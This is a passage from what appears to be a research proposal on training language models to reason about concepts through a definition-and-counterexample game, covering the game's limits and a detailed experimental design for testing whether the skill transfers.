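Another option is to reward conceptual skill indirectly, through tasks where clear concepts are useful. For example, a model could write a rule for sorting complaints and earn a reward when strangers who apply it to new complaints agree with one another. The reward doesn't depend on anyone finding the rule plausible. But a rule that sorts complaints by length would produce excellent agreement, so the developer would also need to measure whether the rule was useful.

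### What the game leaves out

The developer chooses the concept, and in real philosophy that choice can matter more than the definition. For example, a regulator might worry about food labels that give a false impression using only true statements. A perfect definition of lying would be little help, because the regulator needs the concept of misleading people.

The rules also require one definition per word. After thinking about the cheating student, a philosopher might conclude that "lie" conflates two things, breaking a guarantee of truth and trying to deceive. These usually occur together, but the student arguably does the first without the second. The distinction would explain why people disagree about him, but a proposer that drew it would break the one-definition rule. A developer could add a move that splits a concept in two, but a proposer could then use it to avoid every difficult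 case.

Counterexamples cannot help us choose between definitions that agree on every possible case. For example, a triangle can be defined as a polygon with three sides or as a polygon with three angles. No refuter could find a polygon that fits only one of these definitions, so a reason to prefer one has to come from its role in a larger theory. A theory of lying would explain why lying is wrong, when it is excusable and how it resembles breaking a promise, while a definition of lying can have no counterexamples and explain none of these things.

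Sometimes it is best to replace a concept, but the game would discourage a proposer from suggesting this because it rewards agreement with existing verdicts. English speakers long counted whales as fish. Biologists had good reasons to change the category, but a proposer that excluded whales from it would have lost under any adjudicator who followed ordinary usage. Carlsmith lists proposing new ways to divide up the world as one of the things philosophers do. He also suspects that, when scientific understanding changes, there may be no true answer about whether an old concept still applies, and that people partly just choose whether to keep it.

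### How to test for transfer

One experiment could measure all three possible gains. A research group could, for example, collect 60 concepts, train a model on 40 and hold out 20. It should keep related concepts, such as "lie", "deceive" and "mislead", in the same set. The held-out set should include some concepts that philosophers have written little about, so that the model can't just recall the literature.

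The group would then compare an untrained model with three trained versions of it. It would train each version three times, because single runs can mislead, and sample the untrained model three times.

| Version | Training |
|---|---|
| Untrained | None |
| Game | Self-play on the 40 training concepts |
| Text | The same number of tokens of philosophical writing, without passages about the held-out concepts |
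| Shuffled | The same game, but with the adjudicator's verdicts reassigned among the attempts at random |

The text version shows whether reading philosophy would have worked as well, and the shuffled version shows whether the verdicts matter or whether practice at writing about concepts is enough. Self-play uses computing time to generate and judge attempts, so the researchers should report the total computing time for each version as well as the number of tokens.

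A judge model would have to give most of the training verdicts, preferably by commit-first judging. Neither that model nor anyone else who gave training verdicts should help with the final ratings, which would cover three kinds of work.

**Counterexamples.** People write six definitions of each held-out concept, including one that is as good as they can make it. Each version of the model either gives a counterexample or says that it can't find one, and experts judge whether the answer is right. With 360 answers per version, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 32% and 42% accuracy. The real chance would be somewhat lower, because answers about the same concept are not independent.

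Each model defines the held-out concepts in at most 40 words, so it can't win by listing exceptions. An expert then spends ten minutes trying to refute each of the 240 definitions, which would take 40 hours in total.

**Critiques from outside the game.** Each model criticises 50 short texts on subjects such as free will and personal identity, none of which proposes a definition. Experts rate how much each critique weakens its text, using scales like those of Cooper and colleagues. A few texts should have no serious flaw, to detect a model that has learned to claim one in every text. Rating the 600 critiques would take 50 to 150 hours, at 5 to 15 minutes each.

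At five minutes per counterexample, the experiment needs roughly 210 to 310 hours of expert time, plus some repeat ratings to measure agreement. The experts should see the answers unlabeled and in random order. After rating them, they should guess which version wrote each one. If they guess much better than chance, they can tell the versions apart by style, and their ratings may be biased.

The researchers could add a small test of disposition by asking each model to write a fundraising letter from notes that could easily lead to a true but misleading sentence. They would count how often the model avoids the sentence or points out the problem without being asked.

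The most informative comparison is between the game and text versions on the outside critiques. If the game version did clearly better there, that would be good evidence that playing the game improves conceptual reasoning. If it did better only on counterexamples, the training would have produced little more than a useful critic. If it did no better on anything, the experts should rate a sample of the counterexamples that the judge accepted late in training. If they rejected most of these, the judge may be the problem, and it would be worth trying the game again with a better judge.
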